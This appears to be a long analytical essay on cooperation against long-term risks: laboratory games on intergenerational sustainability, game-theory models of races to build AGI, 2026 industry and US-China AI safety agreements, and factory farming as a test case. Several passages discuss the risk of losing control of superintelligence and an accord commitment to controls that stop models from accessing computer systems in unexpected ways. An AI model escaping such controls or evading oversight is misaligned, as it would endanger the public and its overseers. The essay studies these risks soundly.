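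Jochem Marotzke, a climate scientist who worked on the study, argued in *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) that climate protection will work only if those who make the effort also benefit materially in the short term, for example by exporting clean technology.

In another experiment, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) told some players that they had a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the pool themselves (*Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*). This made them more cooperative, unless they were also listening to a recording of people chatting. The researchers hypothesise that the recording made the group seem larger, so players felt less likely to benefit.

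Most of the benefit to Americans from Shulman and Thornley's package would go to people already alive, so the package resembles Chang's version more than the oak trees. The games in which players have no stake are therefore a harsh test of vaccines or nuclear diplomacy and a fairer test of refuges.

### Giving future people a representative

Someone could bargain on behalf of later people if they can't do it themselves. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea with 210 students at a Japanese university. Groups of three discussed two options, chose one, and then divided the money. The first group could take 3,600 yen, which would permanently reduce both options by 900 yen for the groups that followed, or take 2,700 yen and leave the options unchanged. Each later group faced the same choice with the amounts it inherited.

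In some groups, the researchers told one member to negotiate for the benefit of later groups. That person still received a share of the group's money. Sixty per cent of these groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent of the others.

It is tempting to conclude that the representatives persuaded their companions, but an extra vote could produce nearly the same result.

1. If groups decide by majority, the sustainable option will win 28 per cent of the time when each member supports it with a probability of about 35 per cent.
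2. Now replace one member with someone who always supports it. Only one of the other two has to agree.
3. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.65², or 58 per cent.

The groups talked until they reached a decision and didn't have to vote, so this model may be wrong. It also doesn't explain why groups with more members who generally cared about others were more likely to choose the sustainable option, but only when there was no representative. Still, we can't tell from the experiment how well a representative would do with a voice but no vote, like the Welsh commissioner for future generations.

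*Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) reports that adding a representative also failed in earlier field experiments with the general public in Bangladesh. The paper tests an alternative in which people first imagine themselves in the next generation and say what they would ask of the present one, then make their real decision.

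Each of their 97 participants made this kind of choice alone in 36 different situations. People who had first taken the next generation's position chose the sustainable option 44.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.7 per cent for the rest. These raw figures probably understate the effect, because the first group had, by chance, fewer people who generally cared about others. After adjusting for such differences, the gap was about 16 percentage points. The exercise helped most when only a few more selfish choices would exhaust the resource. Even after the exercise, people made the selfish choice more than half of the time.

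### Do people only need binding rules?

Hauser and colleagues conclude optimistically from their experiment that many citizens are ready to make sacrifices and need institutions that help them do so. They add that, among 128 countries, the more democratic ones have more sustainable energy policies. This is weak support, as they partly acknowledge, because a correlation can't show that democracy is the cause. Their main index also includes energy security and affordability, which benefit people now.

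The experiments are better evidence, but the stakes were small. Taking a fair share in the original game cost a player 50 cents. In Lohse and Waichman's version it cost €5 and 68 per cent still cooperated, so the finding isn't limited to 50-cent stakes. Neither study shows what people would do if restraint cost them a tenth of their income. Shahen and colleagues cite a review of 440 papers on games in which one person divides money with another. It found that people became less willing to give as the sums grew.

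Players in the original game also knew exactly how much they could take, and the previous experiments gave good reason to think that cooperation would collapse without that knowledge. Balmford and colleagues tested this by telling some groups only that the limit lay between 30 and 50 units.

| | Limit known to be 40 | Limit between 30 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Pools refilled without a vote | 16.7% | 23.1% |
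| Pools refilled with a vote | 87.5% | 84.6% |

Voting therefore seems to work even under some uncertainty about the limit. But each version had only ten pools, and the true limit was always 40, even when players didn't know it, so a group that aimed for the middle of the range was always safe. If the limit had been equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, a group taking 40 units would have lost the pool almost half of the time. To be completely safe, the group would have had to take no more than 30.

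The groups were small, but a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows if most people are willing to cooperate. If 68 per cent of people cooperate, a vote among 51 people succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time, whereas voluntary restraint by everyone succeeds in only 2 per cent of groups of ten. If most people are unwilling, a larger electorate makes failure more likely. With only 45 per cent willing to cooperate, a group of five will still have a cooperative majority about 41 per cent of the time by luck, but a country of millions almost never will. The outcome in a large electorate therefore depends on whether the sacrifice a precaution requires is small enough for a majority to support it.

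The players also made their decisions by direct vote, whereas most citizens elect somebody to decide for them. Balmford and colleagues cite an experiment in which elected representatives made cooperation worse. Representatives of different countries face a further difficulty, because people care more about their own descendants than about other people's. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* describes two experiments with more than 3,000 participants, one of which involved the national groups of Japan and China. People made more sustainable choices when the future beneficiaries belonged to their own group, and more selfish choices when the beneficiaries belonged to the other group. A measure that prevents extinction protects both groups, so this bias needn't stop a country from supporting one, but it does make it harder to agree on who should pay.

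The most serious limitation is that the researchers imposed the vote. A legislature can do something similar within a country, since it can tax even people who voted against a precaution. No comparable body governs states, which can refuse to join an agreement or leave it later. Hauser and colleagues therefore compare their partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

A selfish player given the choice would refuse to be bound by the vote, because taking 20 units freely pays more than accepting a majority's decision to take 10. If all five players had to consent, and only those willing to take a fair share consented, all five would do so about 15 per cent of the time when 68 per cent of people are willing. Even if the promise of a binding vote raised that share to 88 per cent, all five would consent only about 53 per cent of the time. These odds are the same as if all five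 had to show restraint without a vote.

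## Races in which holding back lets a rival win

In the games described so far, a player who holds back gives up some money. In a race, that player may also let a rival win. Suppose two companies are developing the same powerful technology and one delays its release by six months for testing. It pays for the tests and may also lose the market if the other company doesn't wait. In that case, the delay may not make anyone safer either, because the public will still face the rival's untested version.

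Acting alone is less rewarding in a race than in an ordinary free-rider problem. A country that pays for disease surveillance while its neighbours do nothing still gets some protection, but a company that holds back while its rivals press on may get none.

### Rivals that cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

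Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all teams choose the same safety level s. A team considering cutting its safety by a small amount ε can compare two effects.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
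2. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ.
3. With n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning. If it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n.
4. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n). If this comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

More teams reduce safety because each team is less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry about the harm its own carelessness would do. The table shows the chance of disaster under the model's formulas when capability can vary twice as much as safety (μ = 2).

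| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes every race in the table safer or leaves its risk unchanged. More surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities makes races more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the leading team can see how close the runner-up is and takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

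Extra rivals can also reduce the danger. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. They also note that secrecy makes the race safer in most versions of their model but can hinder the trust that such agreements need. But the teams in the model cannot call off the race, and one of them always builds the AI.

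### Why a bigger catastrophe may not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the same assumption and reaches a bleaker result. Two players are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people can. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and creates a prize V, of which the loser gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, and both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

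Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is 80 per cent and the loser gets nothing.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Payoff from going first | Payoff from following | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −30 | −100 | 70 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 5,000 | −930 | −1,000 | 70 |

Both players would prefer that nobody deployed, which would give each a payoff of 0. But a player who expects the other to deploy is better off by 70 if it deploys first, however terrible the catastrophe is, because the term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs and cancels when the player compares them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

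The race can therefore begin long before the prize is worth the danger.

1. Going first beats following when 0.8V is greater than 10, so racing starts at a prize of 12.5.
2. Deployment is worth the leader's own risk only if 0.8V − 0.2D − 10 is greater than 0.
3. If D is 500, the prize has to exceed 137.5. If D is 1,000, it has to exceed 262.5.

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Its width is the second threshold minus the first, which is 125 when D is 500 and 250 when D is 1,000. (Tan's paper subtracts the second from the first, so its formula has the wrong sign, but the region does widen as D grows.) When the loser gets nothing, any shared catastrophe creates such a region unless safety is certain.

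Even the second threshold is too low for society, because the leader counts only its own loss. If D is 500, a planner who counted both players' losses would wait for a prize of 262.5.

Safer technology narrows the gap. At a 90 per cent chance of safety and a D of 500, racing starts at 11.1 and deployment is worth the leader's risk at 66.7, so the gap falls from 125 to about 56. But in Tan's model, each further improvement in safety takes longer than the last. If research removes the remaining risk at a rate of 20 per cent a year, reaching 80 per cent safety takes about 8 years and reaching 90 per cent about 11.5. A player who expects a rival to deploy next year would expect to lose the race by waiting that long.

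Tan thinks the same logic could apply to autonomous weapons, weapons in space and research that makes pathogens more dangerous. How well it applies depends on how much of the benefit goes to the winner. A laboratory that publishes second can still use what the first one learned, so it is much better off than the loser Tan describes.

### Believing oneself the safer developer

So far, both players have had the same chance of deploying safely. Now suppose that D is 1,000, and that one player thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and the rival's has 79 per cent. If it deploys first for a prize worth nothing, it expects to lose 200 from a possible catastrophe and 10 from the cost of deployment, or 210 in total. If it lets the rival deploy first, it also expects to lose 210. A difference of one percentage point therefore makes it indifferent between waiting and deploying,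 even when the prize is worth nothing.

The catastrophe no longer cancels out, and it now gives the player an extra incentive to race. Tan calls this incentive the saviour premium, which is D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety. The people who fear the catastrophe most may therefore feel the strongest urge to win the race. Tan cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI as examples. On Tan's reading, each has justified building powerful AI by claiming to be safer than the alternative.

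Such a belief can be true. If a rival is certain to deploy a system with a 70 per cent chance of being safe, a developer whose own system has an 80 per cent chance reduces the danger by deploying first. But if the rival might hold back, the developer would be accepting a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe to avoid a 30 per cent chance that arises only if the rival deploys. Deploying first then reduces the danger only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to deploy.

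Two developers can also each believe that the other is less careful, and at least one of them must be wrong. Both have a motive to believe it, because it lets them pursue profit or power while thinking they are protecting others. A developer that races because it is more careful may also become less careful as it races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer with a narrow lead stays ahead by giving up precautions.

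### What if the rival might wait?

Tan's result depends heavily on the assumption that somebody will deploy anyway. Suppose instead that if one player waits, the other deploys with probability q, and that both get 0 if neither deploys. Waiting then costs a player q(1 − π)D on average instead of the full (1 − π)D. With no share for the loser, going first is better when the prize exceeds

[I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D]/π

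| Chance that the rival deploys if the player waits | Racing starts at (D = 500) | Racing starts at (D = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 75 | 137.5 |
| 0% | 137.5 | 262.5 |

A larger catastrophe is a stronger deterrent in every row except the first. Even a 10 per cent chance that the rival will wait is enough for this, although the effect is modest. If the prize is 100 and D is 500, a player should wait if it is at least 70 per cent confident that its rival will too. That threshold falls to 35 per cent when D is 1,000 and to 7 per cent when D is 5,000. So this is a coordination game that becomes easier to solve as the danger grows.

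Tan's own comparison with a nuclear standoff shows how much it matters what happens to the player who waits. In the standoff, Tan assumes that a country survives if it doesn't strike first, so waiting is worth 0 and the cost of war does raise the threshold for attacking.

Tan relies on the same assumption to claim that a "warning shot", a serious AI accident that humanity survives, would do little to slow the race. The accident might raise everyone's estimate of D, but D cancels. The accident could even speed up a developer who thinks it is the safer one. However, it could also change what players believe about one another, and if each sees that the other is frightened, q falls. Leaders might also lower their estimate of π, which raises the starting point of the race even in Tan's version, though only from 12.5 to 20 if the estimate drops from 80 to 50 per cent.

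### When restraint can hold

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI carefully or accelerate. The first to develop it gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country imposes an expected loss of c on both.

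For example, let A be 100, B be 20, x be 30 per cent and c be 30. Country 1's payoff comes first.

| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is careful | 60, 60 | 14, 46 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 46, 14 | 30, 30 |

If Country 2 is careful, Country 1 gets 60 by being careful too and 46 by accelerating, so neither has a reason to break an agreement. If c were only 10, accelerating alone would pay 66, and the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma. In general, mutual restraint is stable when

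c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The right-hand side, 16 in this example, is what a country gains by accelerating while the other is careful, not counting the danger.

Mutual acceleration is also stable, whatever c is. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 bears the cost of 30 whatever it does, so it compares 30 with 14 and accelerates too. This is Tan's cancellation effect again. In both models a player should race if its rival is racing, but only one of them assumes that the rival will race.

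Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the decision before a race starts, when countries can still choose to cooperate, whereas in a race already under way the rival's acceleration is the default. A worried participant might reasonably see it that way, but a race being under way doesn't prove that one side would continue if the other stopped. That depends on the particular rival and can't be derived from the algebra.

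With the RAND payoffs, a country should be careful if it puts the chance that the other will be careful above 16/c. That threshold is 80 per cent when c is 20, 53 per cent when c is 30 and 16 per cent when c is 100. Agreement on how dangerous acceleration is would therefore help even if the two countries liked each other no better.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, makes the same point in terms of the chance that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, destroys humanity. If destruction is as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause is stable once that chance exceeds 50 per cent. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if destruction is 9 times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. One reader objected that the people in charge may value winning very highly, since a successful superintelligence might let them live almost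 indefinitely, and that this would raise the threshold.

The essay is right that the fear of losing to a rival doesn't affect these figures, because nobody loses if both sides pause. But that fear does affect how much the two sides need to trust each other. Suppose the chance of doom is 20 per cent and doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good. If losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, a player needs to be 44 per cent sure that the other will pause before pausing too. If losing is five times that bad, the figure is 71 per cent. A government that expects defeat to mean subjugation may therefore refuse to pause, even if it would prefer that both sides did.

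Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that governments can't consistently use the size of the prize as a reason to race for superintelligence. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it makes war between great powers more likely, presumably because the side falling behind has reason to attack first. They add the risks of losing control of the system and undermining liberal democracy, and conclude that the United States faces a trust problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026) also finds, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

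These arguments work only if leaders believe them. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) explains why the belief may not spread by itself. Overfishing depletes fish stocks, which makes cheating less profitable and lets everyone see the damage. A lead in AI doesn't run out this way, and outsiders may not notice that a company's safety measures are failing. The post concludes that the race remains a prisoner's dilemma as long as each side thinks it can win and keep control of what it builds. Evidence that the winner would probably lose control could change that, but governments would need to see it before the race ended.

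### Time and inspection

Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which AGI has some chance of arriving in each round and countries earn returns from lesser advances in the meantime. If one country breaks the agreement, both accelerate from then on. Suppose a country earns 5 a round when both are careful, 4 when both accelerate and 7 when it accelerates alone. The values in the next table are the same as before, except that c is 10, which was too low for restraint to be stable in a single round.

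| Chance that AGI arrives each round | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 105 | 90 |
| 90% | 61 | 65 |

A country that breaks an agreement to hold back on AGI can expect many rounds of retaliation if AGI is probably far off, but it may win before the other side can respond if AGI is probably imminent. Governments that want an agreement therefore have reason to make one early, even though the danger seems least urgent then.

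Retaliation requires each side to notice when the other has broken the agreement, so Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize inspection. A country that learns its rival is keeping to the agreed precautions has less reason to abandon its own. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge makes races more dangerous, but their model is about a different kind of knowledge. A country has more reason to abandon its precautions when it learns that its rival is only slightly behind.

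If inspectors monitored a rival's computing power, a government could learn whether the rival was breaking a limit and roughly how advanced it was. Tan expects this to make the early part of a race safer, since a country that knows its rival is years behind can take the time to test carefully. Near the end, it could make the race more dangerous, because a country that learns its rival is about to win may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Inspectors could lower that risk by reporting only whether each side was complying, if both governments trusted them to keep the rest secret.

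### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses will work and proposes changing the payoffs instead. One way is to make the leader liable for damage in a way that the follower isn't. Suppose each of the two players loses D = 500 in a catastrophe, and the leader must pay another 1,000 if its system turns out to be unsafe. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, going first costs an extra 200 on average. Racing then starts at (10 + 200)/0.8, or 262.5, which is the planner's threshold. Tan derives the general rule that liability should equal the players' combined loss, 2D.

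Nobody could collect the money after an extinction, so Tan wants developers to deposit it in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. Because forfeiture wouldn't depend on harm, the deposit could also be smaller than Tan's formula implies. Being certain to lose 200 would deter a developer as much as a 20 per cent chance of losing 1,000.

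No one could deposit even a fifth of 2D against human extinction, because at $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. Tan accepts that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks liability would be most effective against accidents that humanity would survive. A smaller deposit would still help somewhat. If the leader stood to lose 100 instead of 1,000 when its system proved unsafe, racing would start at 37.5 instead of 12.5. But a developer who expected victory to bring overwhelming power might accept losing the deposit.

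The other remedy is to make losing less terrible. A windfall clause is a promise, made before anyone knows who will win, to share the gains from AGI. The table shows the effect of different shares when D is 500 and there is no extra liability.

| Loser's share of the prize | Racing starts at |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 |
| 10% | 15.6 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 40% | 62.5 |
| 47.6% | 262.5 |
| 50% | never |

Giving the loser a modest share of the prize achieves little, because the difference between the winner's and loser's shares drives the race. Even if the loser received a quarter of the prize, coming first would still be worth half the prize more than coming second. The race reaches the planner's threshold only when the two shares are almost equal. If D is 1,000, the share the loser must receive rises slightly, to 48.8 per cent.

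A national government could enforce either remedy on companies within its borders by requiring a deposit before deployment and keeping it if a company breaks the rules, but it can't do this to a foreign developer. If the main rival is abroad, liability at home may slow only the country that imposes it, and a government that fears this has reason to keep the liability small.

If states agreed to share the prize, the winner might also break its promise. Tan assumes that the winner would dominate the loser militarily and economically, and a winner that strong could keep everything. If the winner's power were limited enough for others to enforce the bargain, coming second would be less frightening and the bargain less necessary. Joint ownership established before the result is known seems more credible. Armstrong and colleagues' proposal to merge teams into joint projects would create it, provided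 that no partner could take the finished system and shut out the rest.

### AI companies and governments in 2026

In September 2026, Amodei called for a global slowdown in advanced AI development, and Altman and Musk endorsed the idea, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The Indian news agency ANI reported that month that Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

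Anthropic unilaterally took the one step that needn't make it lose the race, since a company can admit evaluators and still develop its next model as fast as before. The other two steps depend on what rivals do, as the coordination models would predict for a developer that wants to slow down but doesn't trust the others to follow.

However, the endorsements are weak evidence that the companies are in such a game, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a general slowdown and then break the agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg's students similarly broke their pledges when they didn't know the threshold. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic is slightly stronger evidence, since outsiders can check whether the evaluators have arrived.

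President Donald Trump rejected the call. Sputnik reports that he dismissed claims that AI could take over the world and said the United States couldn't allow China to take the lead. Either reason alone would justify racing in the RAND model. If acceleration isn't dangerous, c is close to zero and the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma. If China is certain to accelerate anyway, American restraint achieves nothing, even when c is large.

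Later that month, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as instructions to companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine).

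The companies accepted more specific deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the White House said they had agreed to do.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways |
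| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop or release a model, or requires it to share the prize. The auditors could become important later, because Tan's deposit scheme needs an independent party to certify that a system is safe. But a company that hires its own auditor may choose a lenient one, and under the accord it forfeits no deposit if the auditor finds a problem. The six companies might still learn enough about one another's precautions to become slightly less afraid of being undercut, though they would learn nothing about developers in China.

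The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss the danger directly. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November. On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide".

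Bessent didn't describe any limit on development, so the dialogue doesn't oblige either country to slow down. But it could lead both governments to study the same accidents and conclude that acceleration is more dangerous than they had thought. They would then need less trust in each other to hold back. The warning channel does less to build that trust, because each government learns from it when the other has had an accident but not whether the other is speeding up.

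## Whether the persistence of factory farming predicts failure on existential risk

Models and laboratory games can only suggest how people would respond to an existential risk. Another way to judge is to look at how humanity has handled a large moral problem it already knows how to solve. Some critics of longtermism use factory farming as their example. It raises tens of billions of animals a year, many in crowded sheds and cages, to produce meat, eggs and milk cheaply.

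Krimsey, who has run a vegan restaurant and written books about veganism, set out the argument in October 2025. It goes roughly as follows.

1. Longtermists assume that humanity can agree on a goal, work towards it across cultures and centuries, and act with compassion on a huge scale.
2. Ending factory farming would take the same abilities but should be easier. The suffering is happening now, anyone can see it, and people could stop it by changing their diets and laws.
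3. Humanity has not ended it.
4. So there is little reason to expect humanity to steer the far future well, where the problems are more abstract and harder to prove.

The persistence of factory farming may be evidence that humanity lacks abilities it will need to deal with existential risks. Or it may help cause later failures, by getting people used to ignoring those who can't speak for themselves. Ending factory farming would help protect the future only if it contributes to those failures. The first possibility is easier to test, because voters, shoppers, companies and governments have all had to decide how much they would give up to treat animals better.

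### Why people vote to ban the eggs they buy

In November 2018, 63 per cent of California voters backed Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. Shops already sold cage-free eggs for about $1 more a dozen, but only 25 per cent of consumers bought them, according to *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare* (Woolley, 2026). *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) also used Nielsen's retail sales records for 2018, but put the cage-free share of eggs sold at 15 per cent. Across almost 19,000 voting precincts, support for the ban exceeded the cage-free share of local sales by an average of 47 percentage points.

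The same person can sensibly do both, even though it looks like hypocrisy. It would be bad news for prevention if people supported sacrifices only until they had to make them. Suppose 1,000 people each buy a carton of eggs from caged hens, and one of them dislikes each of these cartons, whoever buys it, as much as losing one cent. Cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more, the average difference that Vukina and colleagues found.

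1. If she switches alone, she pays $1.37 and there is one fewer carton from caged hens, which is worth one cent to her.
2. If a ban passes, she pays the same $1.37 and there are 1,000 fewer, which is worth $10 to her.
3. So she buys the cheaper eggs and votes to ban them.

She would support the ban even if preventing the sale of each carton were worth only 0.14 cents to her. Her vote is very unlikely to decide the result, but this reduces the expected cost and benefit of her vote equally, because she pays the higher price only if the ban passes. Better treatment of hens is a public good for everyone who cares about hens, and a binding rule removes the free riding, as the binding votes did in Hauser and colleagues' experiment.

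Woolley estimates how much of the gap this explains by comparing egg sales with votes in 19,061 precincts. The median shopper would pay only 11 cents more for a dozen cage-free eggs, which actually cost $1.06 more. But the median voter valued Proposition 12 at about $20 a year. About $17 of this was for better lives for hens across the whole market, which no shopper could bring about alone, and only $2.60 was for the voter's own eggs.

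Voters may instead have supported the ban because voting is a cheap way to feel generous. If one vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the outcome, voting for a law that would cost the voter $20 a year has an expected cost of 0.002 cents a year. Woolley has some evidence that voters did consider the price. Fewer people voted for the ban where supermarket chains' decisions about what to stock made it more expensive for shoppers. But some of the $17 could still reflect the pleasure of voting for a good cause.

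Vukina and colleagues also found a wider gap where cage-free eggs cost more, as their free-riding model predicts. This is weaker support, because a high price deters shoppers regardless of why they voted as they did.

An experiment with real food and money points to other causes as well. In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019), people chose a snack and then voted on whether to ban the snacks made with eggs from caged hens. According to an earlier account of the work, *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, about 80 per cent of those who had chosen such a snack in the basic version voted for the ban. Lusk points out in *Why don't we vote like we shop* that this result can't be due to vegans and others who never buy eggs, since the same people made both choices.

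The experiment gave some evidence that people don't realise which eggs they are buying and that they follow what others do, but none for the public-good explanation. However, that motive was unlikely to appear in this experiment, because banning a few snacks in one room does almost nothing for hens.

Ignorance does seem to play a part. Lusk (2010), in *The effect of proposition 2 on the demand for eggs in California*, found that demand for cage-free and organic eggs in San Francisco and Oakland rose with press coverage before an earlier state vote on cages. In a study described in Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?*, people underestimated how many animals live on factory farms, and those with a better idea of the number wanted a bigger price cut before they would give up a ban on cages.

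What people buy is therefore a poor guide to what they would accept for a shared benefit. If Krimsey's argument relied only on purchases, California would be a counterexample, because a majority there chose to pay more when everyone else had to as well.

### Where voters stopped

Voters have been much less willing to support measures that would change farming more deeply.

| Ballot | Proposal | Result |
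|---|---|---|
| California, 2008 | Give hens, pregnant pigs and veal calves room to turn around and stretch | 63% yes |
| Massachusetts, 2016 | End the sale of eggs, pork and veal from tightly confined animals | 78% yes |
| California, 2018 | Set minimum space for the same animals and make all eggs cage-free | 63% yes |
| Switzerland, 2022 | End factory farming within 25 years, and apply the same standards to imported food | 63% no |
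| Denver, 2024 | Ban slaughterhouses within the city | about 64% no |

The Swiss proposal would have bound everyone, so free riding can't explain its defeat. Some voters presumably thought it would cost too much, and others may not have thought Swiss farms treated animals badly. The Denver ban would have closed the city's one slaughterhouse, which slaughtered lambs. A voter who cared about lambs could still have opposed it, since the workers would have lost their jobs and another plant could have slaughtered the lambs instead. California's rule avoided part of this problem by covering all eggs sold in the state, wherever the hens lived.

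Some opinion polls have found more support for bans than the Swiss and Denver votes did, but they are not a reliable guide to how people would vote. In one American survey, 49 per cent of people supported a ban on factory farming and 47 per cent a ban on slaughterhouses. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities described the case for banning slaughterhouses and asked people whether they agreed, support was only 16 to 20 per cent. It fell to 8 per cent among people who knew they would have to explain their answer.

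Diets have changed even less. Woolley and two co-authors studied grocery records for 40,000 to 60,000 American households and found that the share buying no meat in a given month rose from about 5 per cent in 2004 to 6.2 per cent by the end of 2019. The share buying no animal products rose from 0.5 to 1.3 per cent. Some of this change reversed in 2020, when the pandemic led people to eat more at home. Total meat consumption stayed level or rose.

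The ballots suggest that a majority will accept a binding rule that costs little and doesn't change what they eat. Precautions such as vaccine research or wastewater monitoring meet both conditions. Giving up a valuable technology would be closer to what the Swiss rejected.

### Company pledges and the delayed European ban

Over the past decade, many food companies have promised to stop using eggs from caged hens, often by the end of 2025. A 2025 report by the campaign group Compassion in World Farming found that companies had on average completed 79 per cent of the change, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *EU Livestock Strategy revives cage-free farming push as Brussels targets protein security*. Most of the promised change has therefore happened, even though no law required it in many places. The average doesn't show how many companies kept their promise in full, since four companies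 that had finished and one that hadn't started would average 80 per cent.

Shoppers may have done little to make the companies keep their pledges. Faunalytics' *How Consumers Compare Caged And Cage-Free Eggs* found that 79 per cent of people surveyed said they would support a cage-free pledge by the shop they used. Fewer than 20 per cent said that their shop had made one, and more than half didn't know whether it had. Respondents cared most about price when buying eggs.

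The European Union tried to replace such promises with a law. EU citizens who collect a million signatures can ask the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to act. The campaign "End the Cage Age" gathered about 1.4 million, and in June 2021 the Commission said it would propose a ban on cages by the end of 2023, but it missed that deadline. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *Οι πολίτες αποκτούν λόγο και η Κομισιόν υποχρεώσεις* (2026), cites a Financial Times report that the Commission dropped the plan in September 2023, while its president was campaigning for a second term. A draft study had estimated that the ban would raise the industry's costs by about 15 per cent.

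In February 2024, the Commission wrote to the campaigners that it still intended to act but gave no new date, according to Adnkronos' *Gabbie animali*. The campaigners sued the next month. The Commission told the court that its original timetable was only indicative, as The Brussels Times' *Civil society against the Commission* reports. On 25 November 2026, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed to act because it had not set a new timetable (The Brussels Times' *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'*). The judges didn't set a deadline for the proposal, and the Commission could in theory still drop it by formally withdrawing its promise.

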